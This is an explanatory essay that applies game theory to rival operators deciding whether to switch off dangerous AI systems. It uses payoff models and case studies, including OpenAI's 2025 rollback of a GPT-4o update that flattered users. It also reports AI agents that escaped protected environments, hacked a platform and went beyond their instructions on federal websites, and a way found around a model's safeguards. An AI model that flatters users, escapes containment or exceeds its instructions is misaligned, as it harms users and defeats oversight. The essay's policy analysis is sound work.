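# Is switching off AI a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or chicken?

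## Switching off a running AI system as a game between two rivals

The operator of a running AI system, whether a firm or a state, might find that the system is dangerous because it deceives users or has begun to take actions nobody authorised. The obvious remedy is to switch it off, but that choice is harder if a rival runs a comparable system with comparable faults. An operator that stops alone loses customers or military advantage to the rival, and part of the danger remains because the rival's system is still running. What each side should do therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers three main models of this standoff: the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and chicken.

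Each model leads to a different policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off with both systems off, but each does better by running its own, whatever the other does, so a joint shutdown lasts only as long as someone enforces it. In an assurance game, often called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to run if the other runs, so a joint shutdown holds once each trusts the other. In chicken, each side wants the other to stop but would rather stop alone than have both systems run, so each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other stops first. A government that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma may refuse a shutdown because it can't be enforced, even though trust would be enough. A government that makes the opposite mistake may switch off its system while its rival keeps running.

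Switching off, or halting, means stopping a system that is running and in use. Pausing development means stopping or slowing work on more capable systems while existing ones keep running. Most formal work on AI rivalry concerns pausing. The two decisions can have the same structure, but a shutdown takes away something people are using today, while a pause puts a future advantage at risk. A result about pausing applies to a shutdown only if each rival ranks the possible outcomes in the same order in both cases.

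### Terms and origins

Two rivals, A and B, each run a suspect AI system. Each chooses whether to stop its system or keep it running, without knowing the other's choice, so there are four possible outcomes. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one side, counting everything that side cares about. The type of game depends only on the order of the payoffs, but their sizes also matter once probabilities are involved.

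A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the rival does. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. An outcome is self-enforcing if each side keeps to it from self-interest once it expects the other to do so. The background paper to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics recounts John Nash's proof, published in 1950 and 1951, that every game with finitely many options has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random. It also describes how Thomas Schelling, in 1960, turned attention from games of pure opposition, such as chess, to the much more common kind in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Two operators of dangerous systems are in that position, since both want to avoid a disaster and each wants to be ahead.

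The prisoner's dilemma began with an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each confess or stay silent, and the name first appeared in print in 1957. The assurance game comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a deer only if all stay at their posts, while any of them can run off after a hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces the name "assurance game" to *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967). Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Bertrand Russell compared nuclear brinkmanship to it in *Common sense and nuclear warfare* (1959).

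A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma can differ by a single payoff. In a later lecture, Skyrms (2007) used a stag hunt in which a player who cooperates gets 3 if the partner also cooperates and 1 if not, while a player who defects gets 2 either way. Raising only the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 2 to 4, turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. The problem then becomes one of enforcement rather than trust, so anyone who assigns a real standoff to one of these games should be able to say what value they assume for that payoff and why.

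### A model of the decision

The following model is an illustration made for this text. Its numbers measure nothing real, and it serves only to show which comparisons decide the game. It has four quantities. The harm to the operator, h, is the expected damage that a running system does to the side that runs it. The harm to the rival, x, is the expected damage that it does to the other side. The gain from running alone, g, is what a side wins by keeping its system on while the rival's is off, and the loss from stopping alone, c, is what a side loses to its rival by being the only one to switch off. The payoffs to one side are then these:

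| Own choice | Rival stops | Rival runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −c − x |
| Run | g − h | −h − x |

Payoffs are measured relative to a joint shutdown, which counts as zero for both sides. If only one side keeps its system running, it gains g and bears the damage from its own system, while the side that stopped loses c and still suffers x from the rival's system. If both run, neither has an advantage, and each bears harm from both systems.

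The table simplifies the game in three ways. It leaves out the dependence cost, d, which a side incurs by switching off, regardless of what the rival does, because its users and institutions rely on the system. It covers only one round, although repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. It also gives both sides the same payoffs, although a leader and a laggard may well have different ones.

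We can find a player's best choice by comparing the two entries in each column. If the rival stops, running yields g − h and stopping yields 0, so running is better exactly when g is larger than h. If the rival runs, running yields −h − x and stopping yields −c − x. The x cancels, so running is better exactly when c is larger than h. The best choice therefore depends on which of the two differences, g − h and c − h, is positive. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls the first difference "greed", which is what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. It calls the second "fear", which is what a player saves by defecting when the other defects too.

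If h is below both g and c, greed and fear are both positive, running is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With g = 4, c = 6, h = 2 and x = 0 the payoffs are as follows (A's payoff comes first in each cell, then B's):

| g = 4, c = 6, h = 2 | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| A runs | 2, −6 | −2, −2 |

Both sides run and get −2, though each would have got 0 if both had stopped. Trust doesn't help, because even if A is certain that B will stop, A gets 2 by running and only 0 by stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs, so better information about the rival would not lead to a shutdown either.

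A regulator or treaty body can change the game by imposing a penalty on any side that runs. In the model, the penalty adds to h. A penalty of 3 raises the effective h from 2 to 5, which removes the greed but leaves the fear, turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty of 6 raises it to 8 and makes stopping dominant. An enforcer could choose either penalty, but with the smaller one the sides would still need to trust each other.

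Because x drops out of the comparison, the damage that a side's system does to its rival doesn't affect that side's choice, however large the damage is. If x = 50 in the example, each side loses 52 when both run, but running still beats stopping by 2 if the rival stops and by 4 if it runs. So a system that mostly damages others and does little harm to its own operator puts the operators in a prisoner's dilemma. A large x does increase what both sides would gain from an enforced shutdown. Clifton lists arms races among the most prominent uses of the prisoner's dilemma, and they fit this pattern because a weapon is designed to have a large x and a small h. Whether a suspect AI system resembles a weapon in this respect is an empirical question, and probably the most important one the model raises.

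If h lies between a lower g and a higher c, only fear is left, and the game is an assurance game. Keep g = 4 and c = 6 and raise h to 5:

| g = 4, c = 6, h = 5 | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| A runs | −1, −6 | −5, −5 |

There are now two equilibria, one in which both operators stop and one in which both run. If B stops, A prefers 0 to −1 and stops as well. If B runs, A prefers −5 to −6 and runs as well. Both operators prefer a joint shutdown to any other outcome in the table, but if their systems are already on, they start from the equilibrium in which both run. If each expects the other to keep running, both systems stay on, even if neither operator is greedy or reckless.

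Raise h again, to 8, and it exceeds both g and c:

| g = 4, c = 6, h = 8 | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −6, −4 |
| A runs | −4, −6 | −8, −8 |

Stopping is now the dominant strategy, so each side switches off out of self-interest, without a treaty or any knowledge of its rival's plans. An operator could still make a mistake by underestimating h. A firm that believes h is 5 when it is actually 8 will behave as if it were in the assurance game.

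Chicken appears if h lies between a lower c and a higher g, so that greed is positive and fear is not. Swap the two stakes, so that g = 6 and c = 4, and set h = 5:

| g = 6, c = 4, h = 5 | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| A runs | 1, −4 | −5, −5 |

Each side does better to stop if its rival runs (−4 rather than −5) and to run if its rival stops (1 rather than 0). The two equilibria without randomising therefore each have one system on and one off, and each side prefers the one in which its own system stays on. A joint shutdown is not self-enforcing, because either side would switch back on once it felt sure the other would stay off. In a third equilibrium, each side stops with probability one half, so both systems stay on one time in four, which corresponds to the crash in the drivers' game.

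The danger in chicken comes largely from attempts to win it. Clifton describes drivers who conspicuously throw out their steering wheels so that the other has to swerve, and warns that AI systems or their overseers may want to make comparable commitments as early as possible. The operator of a running system might do something similar by building it so deeply into other services that no rival expects it ever to be switched off. But a small penalty can be enough to change the game. In the example, any penalty above 1 makes stopping dominant, because fear is already absent and there is only a little greed to offset.

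Whether assurance or chicken can occur depends on whether g or c is larger, and people who argue about AI races seldom distinguish the two quantities. If they are equal, neither game can occur, and as h rises the prisoner's dilemma changes directly into a game in which stopping is dominant. We would expect g and c to be equal in a strict contest between matched rivals, where whatever one side gains the other loses. c would be larger for a state that believes it would lose its independence if a rival took the lead, because falling behind would hurt it more than getting ahead would help. A firm with little market share to lose, in a market that one winner might take whole, could expect to gain more by getting ahead than it would lose by falling behind, which would make g larger.

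If g exceeded h, c and x combined, a joint shutdown would no longer be the best the two sides could do together, because they would do better on average by tossing a coin for the right to run. Clifton excludes such cases from the definition of a social dilemma, and none of the examples here includes one.

### How much confidence the assurance game requires

In the assurance game the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to stop. Call that probability p. A side that stops gets 0 with probability p and −c − x otherwise. A side that runs gets g − h with probability p and −h − x otherwise. The x cancels once more. Stopping beats running by h − g if the rival stops and falls short of it by c − h if the rival runs, so stopping is at least as good when

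p(h − g) ≥ (1 − p)(c − h).

Rearranged, this becomes

p ≥ (c − h) / (c − g).

The right-hand side is the required confidence, the lowest probability of the rival stopping at which a side does better by stopping too. With g = 4, c = 6 and h = 5, it is (6 − 5) / (6 − 4), or 1/2. It rises to 75% at h = 4.5 and falls to 25% at h = 5.5. Evidence that a system harms its own operator therefore favours a joint shutdown well before it makes stopping dominant, because each side needs less confidence that the other will stop.

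Risk dominance identifies the safer equilibrium for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Such a player might treat the rival's two choices as equally likely and pick whatever does better on average. The equilibrium in which both players make that choice is the risk-dominant one. Joint shutdown is risk-dominant if the required confidence is below 1/2, and joint running is risk-dominant if it is above 1/2. In the example with h = 5, the required confidence is exactly 1/2, so a side with no information is indifferent. In general, this happens when h is halfway between g and c.

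Skyrms gives hunters a payoff of 4 for a deer caught together, 3 for a hare and nothing for hunting deer alone. A hunter therefore needs to be at least 3/4 confident that the other will hunt deer before doing the same. One who thinks the odds are even goes after the hare, although both hunters would prefer the deer. Skyrms concludes that rational players can still reach the better equilibrium, but that they need "a measure of trust".

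Other kinds of caution favour stopping less. A planner who prepares for the worst case compares −6, the worst result of stopping, with −5, the worst result of running, and runs. The same planner would run even at h = 5.9, where a 5% chance that the rival stops is enough to justify stopping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that worst-case reasoning suits games of pure opposition, in which the rival is trying to hurt you, and makes less sense in a stag hunt, where the rival may be happy to see you do well. Military planners do not always accept that a rival may be happy to see them do well, and when they don't, an assurance game between states may be harder to solve than one would expect from the payoffs.

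Robert Aumann's chapter *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) is the standard source of doubt that the two sides could solve the problem by talking. Aumann argued that an agreement to play an equilibrium is fragile when each player strictly prefers a particular choice by the other, whatever it does itself. The assurance example has this feature, because A does better if B stops, whether A itself stops (0 rather than −6) or runs (−1 rather than −5). A therefore has reason to promise a shutdown whether or not it intends one, so B learns nothing from the promise. In Skyrms's version of the stag hunt, by contrast, a hare hunter does not care what the other hunter does and so has no motive to mislead.

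Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, tested Aumann's argument in experiments with simple two-player coordination games and found support for it. Without communication, play converged on the equilibrium that was worse for both players. Communication before play moved people towards the better one, but how well it worked depended on the payoffs. So in an assurance game, "self-enforcing" means that a side will keep to the shutdown if it expects the other to, but exchanging promises may not be enough to create that expectation.

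A visible move can do more than a promise. Suppose A switches off first and B sees it. In the assurance example, B then gets 0 by stopping and −1 by running, so it stops too. A doesn't have to rely on B's word, but it must be right about B's payoffs and bear the loss of being the only side switched off until B responds. In the chicken example, the side that moves first instead commits itself to running, and the other stops. In the prisoner's dilemma, B runs whatever A does. The value of a public shutdown as a signal therefore depends on the game, and A cannot tell which game it is in from its own payoffs alone.

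### Dangers that need one system and dangers that need two

So far, each system has done the same harm whether or not the rival's system is on, but many dangers do not work this way. Suppose the only harm is a single catastrophe that would reduce each side's payoff by 10, and keep g = 4 and c = 6. In one version the catastrophe happens if either system runs, and in the other it happens only if both do.

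| Payoff to one side | One running system is enough | It takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| This side runs alone | 4 − 10 = −6 | 4 |
| This side stops alone | −6 − 10 = −16 | −6 |
| Both run | −10 | −10 |

If one running system is enough to cause the catastrophe, this is an assurance game. A side whose rival stops should also stop, since 0 is better than −6. A side whose rival runs should run, since the catastrophe will happen anyway and stopping would add the competitive loss. Stopping is again the better choice only if a side thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to stop. If it takes both systems, the game is chicken. A side whose rival stops can run safely and get 4, while a side whose rival runs should stop and accept −6 to avoid −10. The stakes and the size of the catastrophe are the same in both games, which differ only in how many running systems it takes to cause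 it.

A single running AI system could endanger both rivals if it escaped its operator's control and attacked infrastructure everywhere, whereas two automated military systems could escalate against each other only if both were running. Destructive conflict between AI systems is a main concern of Clifton's agenda. People who worry about loss of control and people who worry about escalation may therefore be looking at different games, even where they agree on how bad the outcome would be.

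The two cases still differ when K, the harm the catastrophe does to each side, is larger. If one running system is enough to cause the catastrophe, the required confidence is c / (K − g + c), which falls from 1/2 at K = 10 to about 6% at K = 100. It never reaches zero, so stopping never becomes dominant. If it takes both systems, the game is chicken for any K above c. A larger K then gives each side a stronger wish for someone to stop, but makes neither more willing to be the one who does.

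Economists draw the same distinction among public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that the total supply of a public good need not be the sum of contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under a best-shot rule, the largest does. If one running system can cause a catastrophe, safety is a weakest-link good, because a single operator who carries on is enough to put everyone at risk. If a catastrophe takes two systems, safety is a best-shot good, because one shutdown protects everyone. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, describe the equilibria as matching contributions for weakest-link goods, because nobody gains by exceeding the lowest contribution, and free-riding by all but one party for best-shot goods. Hovi (1986),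 in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, had already argued that many public-goods problems are not prisoner's dilemmas and that the right game depends on the situation.

Experimental evidence supports the difference in behaviour. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in sequence under weakest-link, best-shot and ordinary summing rules. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free-riding is least under the weakest-link rule and greatest under the best-shot rule. The participants had no running system to switch off and no users to disappoint, so the direction of the effect is probably a better guide to AI than its size.

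Most real goods lie between the extremes, so the labels need care. Arce and Sandler describe a case in which a contribution costs its giver 2, one contribution is worth 3 to each country, and two together are worth 4. They class it as "weaker-link", a softened form of weakest-link. But the game is chicken, because the first contribution is worth more to its giver than it costs, while the second adds only 1, which is less than it costs.

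When both sides are running a system, they tend towards an assurance game if switching off the first system removes little harm and switching off the second removes a great deal. They tend towards chicken if switching off the first removes most of the harm. Which game they are in depends on whether c is greater than the harm a side avoids by being the only one to stop, and whether g is greater than the harm it avoids by joining a rival who has stopped.

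Uncertainty also puts most AI dangers somewhere in between. Suppose each running system has an independent chance of causing the catastrophe. If the chance is 10% and the catastrophe costs each side 80, a side's own system adds an expected harm of 8 when the rival's is off and 7.2 when it is on. Both figures are above the stakes of 4 and 6, so stopping is dominant. If the chance is instead 80% and the cost 10, the system still adds 8 when the rival's is off, but only 1.6 when it is on, because the rival's system would probably have caused the catastrophe anyway. That is below both stakes, so the game becomes an assurance game. One system running alone causes the same expected harm in both cases, but a side has less reason to stop alone in the second, where each system is more likely to cause the catastrophe.

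A serious objection to that last result is that it assumes a side that stops alone still cares about its competitive loss of 6 after the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is bad enough, market share and military rank will no longer matter. Suppose the competitive loss is dropped whenever disaster occurs. In the version where one system is certain to cause disaster, stopping alone and running together then both yield −10. Stopping is never worse than running and is sometimes better, so neither side has a reason to run. In the 80% example, the same correction makes stopping better whatever the rival does. The assurance game for a danger that one system can cause therefore requires a catastrophe that leaves something to compete for. That seems right for a great financial or industrial accident, but not for human extinction. If extinction were the danger, an operator who accepted the 80% figure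 and kept running because the rival was running would be making a mistake even when judged by self-interest alone.

The same distinction applies with more than two operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a classification by Bovens, in which a many-player chicken is a game where cooperating is the better choice when few others cooperate, and a many-player stag hunt is one where it is the better choice when most others do. If any single system can cause the catastrophe, an operator has to be confident that every rival will stop, not just one. If the required confidence is 1/2, as in the table, and four rivals decide independently, each of them must be about 84% likely to switch off before it makes sense for the fifth operator to do so.

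## OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, a case where stopping alone pays

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. OpenAI acted alone while its competitors' chatbots kept running, and it did not mention a competitor in either of the two accounts it published. This is about as close as a real case comes to the game in which stopping is the dominant strategy.

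### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI traced the fault to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which reward signals score the model's responses and the model becomes more likely to produce those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

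Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have shown whether the testers were right. It released the update based on the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

The warning was more specific than that, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to keep conversations going, and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. But the trial had shown that people were more likely to return to HH daily. OpenAI had therefore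 measured the competitive advantage it stood to gain, but had only the team's impression of the harm.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about five days, including about three at full scale before the rollback began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

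OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a late-March release, and report that it was one of the versions Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why stopping was the better choice

Rival chatbots were running throughout, so OpenAI had to weigh the harm to itself, h, against the loss from stopping alone, c. It stopped, which suggests that it judged h to be larger. That rules out the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, in which a side does better to run if its rival runs. It doesn't rule out chicken, in which a side does better to stop if its rival runs. The game was chicken if OpenAI would have kept the update had its competitors switched off their own chatbots, which requires the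 gain from running alone, g, to be larger than h. Otherwise, stopping was a dominant strategy. The gain probably wasn't larger, because the complaints came from OpenAI's own users, who would have found the flattery just as irritating if Google's chatbot had been offline.

Most of this harm reached OpenAI through its users and its reputation. People complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Legal liability took longer to arise, so in April it could only have counted as something OpenAI expected. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, and their son had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update. Concern for users belongs in h too, but outsiders can't tell how much weight it had.

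OpenAI also lost little by stopping, because it had a working earlier version. It didn't have to take ChatGPT offline, so c was only the advantage of HH over GG. The loss from dependence, d, was close to zero, since people could go on using the chatbot for the same things. Suppose an update does 2 of harm to its operator. If the only alternative is to take the whole chatbot offline, with g = 4 and c = 6, the operator is in a prisoner's dilemma and keeps the update running. If it can restore a version that is nearly as good, g and c might both fall to 1, and stopping becomes dominant although the harm is still 2.

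A rollback is therefore a mild form of switching off. The result does not apply to an operator whose earlier versions all have the same fault, or whose customers cannot do their work with the older system.

### When the harm does not come back

GG is a good test of how far this logic applies, because OpenAI kept it running the same week it withdrew HH. GG was less conspicuously sycophantic and had larger technical advantages, so OpenAI seems to have judged h to be lower than c. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not tie each case to a particular version. But this kind of harm affects a small share of users, in private and often over weeks or months, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

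Competition mattered more later in the year. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, a less validating model, and some users felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI did not bring back HH, but offering a safer product now visibly put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which it had not done in April.

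Stopping is therefore dominant only if the harm reaches the operator soon enough and visibly enough to affect its decision, and is larger than both g and c. If any of these conditions fails, the game can change. Suppose a system does 40 of harm to the public, and lost customers and lawsuits bring a fifth of it back to the operator. Then h is 8, and with g = 4 and c = 6 stopping is dominant. If the operator thinks there is only a 60% chance that it will suffer this loss, h falls to 4.8 and the game is an assurance game, in which the operator should stop only if it is at least 60% confident that its rival will stop too. If the loss is also years away and the operator gives it half weight, h is 2.4 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the harm to the public is still 40.

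The AI incidents of 2026 met these conditions less well than the sycophantic update did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits against five AI companies, describes how hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another organisation's online platform. The direct damage fell on that organisation, and according to the complaint, OpenAI did not discover what had happened until days later.

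If the someone else is the rival, the damage counts as x. Compare two systems that each do 8 of harm in total, again with g = 4 and c = 6. When all of it falls on the operator, stopping is dominant. When only 2 falls on the operator and 6 on the rival, the payoffs are these:

| h = 2, x = 6 | B stops | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −12, 2 |
| A runs | 2, −12 | −8, −8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides run the system and each gets −8. Joint running also gives each side −8 with the other system, but neither side would choose it there.

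### Liability as a way to change the game

Liability law can undo this shift by making the operator pay for damage to others. In the example, if each side must compensate its rival for a share s of the damage, the operator's effective harm rises to 2 + 6s. When s is above one third, this harm exceeds g and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. When s is above two thirds, it also exceeds c, and stopping is dominant. If both sides run, the payments cancel out and each still loses 8. The rule works because a side can avoid paying by switching off, whatever its rival does.

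An operator's incentive to stop depends on the share of the harm it expects to pay for, and for AI that share is still uncertain. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits in November 2025 and 33 coordinated suits a year later, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A judgment may come years after a release, or never, so it is unlikely to make a company act as fast as OpenAI did after a weekend of complaints.

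A harder limit is that a firm can't pay more than it owns or has insured. The nonprofits' complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's share registration statement that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. If the operator in the example could pay at most 3, its effective harm would stop at 5 however large x became. Liability could then produce an assurance game but never make stopping dominant. It would probably do even less between states, since no court could easily make one pay the other.

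The nonprofits want a court order rather than damages. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they are asking a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The order would mainly pause development. Because the court would enforce it against all five, none could overtake another by carrying on, though all of them could lose ground to a company outside the court's reach.

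Stopping together can also expose companies to antitrust suits. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports on a suit alleging that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown, which reduced the value of their customers' subscriptions. A company that withdraws a product on its own, as OpenAI did in 2025, makes no agreement that plaintiffs could challenge in such a suit.

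### Would fear of losing control be enough?

The worst danger, an AI system escaping human control, may need no liability law. The operator would suffer as much as anyone, so h would already include the damage, and a well-informed operator would switch off alone. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for the operator and its own system has a 10% chance of causing it, h is 10, well above stakes of 4 and 6. The argument that a race between states defeats itself rests on a similar idea.

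But an operator acts on its own estimate of the danger. It is in an assurance game if it believes the chance is 5%, and in a prisoner's dilemma if it believes the chance is 3%. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the chance, and a company with revenue at stake has a motive to prefer the lower figure. Even an operator that accepts the 10% may discount a loss that is years away, and if it gives that loss half weight, h is back to 5.

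An operator may also think that a rival's system would cause the catastrophe anyway. If five rivals each run a system with an independent 10% chance of causing it, the chance that none of them does is about 59%. A sixth operator's system then adds 5.9 of expected harm, just below the competitive loss of 6 from stopping alone, so the operator keeps running it as long as the others run theirs. As before, this reasoning fails if the catastrophe would leave nothing to compete for. The expected competitive loss is then 59% of 6, or about 3.5, which is less than 5.9, so stopping alone is better. If an operator that fears extinction still keeps its system running, doubt and discounting explain this better than its rivals' behaviour does.

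Some people inside the companies do give high estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Anthropic continues to run its models, which may be consistent with that estimate. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but considers the risk from current models low. He worries about AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors. On that view, h is small for the systems now running, and the fear of losing control is a reason to pause development rather than to switch anything off.

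OpenAI has paused development alone. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company stopped training its latest models in September 2026, for the second time in three months, after its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that training resumed about four weeks later, with tighter security and no internet access for the models in training. The incidents had affected outsiders, but lawmakers and technical experts were by then putting pressure on AI companies, which may have made the incidents harmful enough to OpenAI itself for a short pause to be worthwhile.

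## The 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and the cost of dependence

On 12 June 2026, three days after launch, Anthropic switched off its two most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide to comply with a US export-control order. Its older models and its rivals' models stayed on, and access to the two models returned on 1 July. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, described the order as the first time a government had blocked access to a live model of this kind. The dependence cost, d, hardly mattered when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, but it mattered more here because Anthropic's customers lost a product that had no equal on the market.

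### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. Fable 5 has strong safeguards that make it safer for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The government called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios, but Anthropic kept them running.

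The order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 for everyone by about 10 pm.

Anthropic declined to stop alone when officials asked, but stopped within five hours when the law required it. In the game, the legal order worked like a very large penalty for running. But it applied only to Anthropic, so the company bore both d and the loss from stopping alone, c. Its earlier refusal doesn't show that c or d was large, because Anthropic also believed that the harm from running, h, was very small.

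The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government more early access to powerful future models for testing. The shutdown ended because Anthropic reduced the danger as the government saw it, and no rival had to do anything.

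### Whether stopping one model removed the danger

The two sides still disagree about what the danger was. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof". Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

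Concern about Chinese access may also have been a motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, though it is unclear how the White House learned of this. *Anthropic's most advanced AI models could be restored shortly* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Wired report that officials objected to the South Korean company SK Telecom having access to Mythos 5 because of its alleged ties to China. SK Telecom denied having such ties.

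Anthropic's main defence affects which game fits the case. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the ability that worried the government. When it later tested this, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce this, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter in which nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

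If that is right, switching off Fable 5 removed almost none of the danger, since an attacker could have used a rival's model or one of Anthropic's older ones. One running system is then enough to cause the harm, and an operator that stops alone bears the full competitive disadvantage while adding very little safety. An administration official disagreed, telling Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. If so, only one company could cause the harm, and stopping it removed the danger, at least until a rival caught up. According to the open letter, Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

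The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on this particular technique. However, Anthropic tested only what was in Amazon's report, and it describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A broader way around the safeguards could have exposed abilities that no rival offered. Anthropic says nobody had found one, and that government researchers agreed the safeguards were very strong.

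### What nineteen days without the model cost

The accounts of disruption come from people with reason to be alarmed, and they contain few numbers. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British researchers had been studying Fable 5, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. A hospital can suspend a pilot without turning patients away. *90 Minutes To Shutdown*, a report on the effect on Indian business, quotes the head of a security firm calling the shutdown "an operational shock, not a policy abstraction". Another executive said that a company can lose entire processes it has redesigned around AI. That is plausible in general, but few companies can have redesigned much around a model that was three days old.

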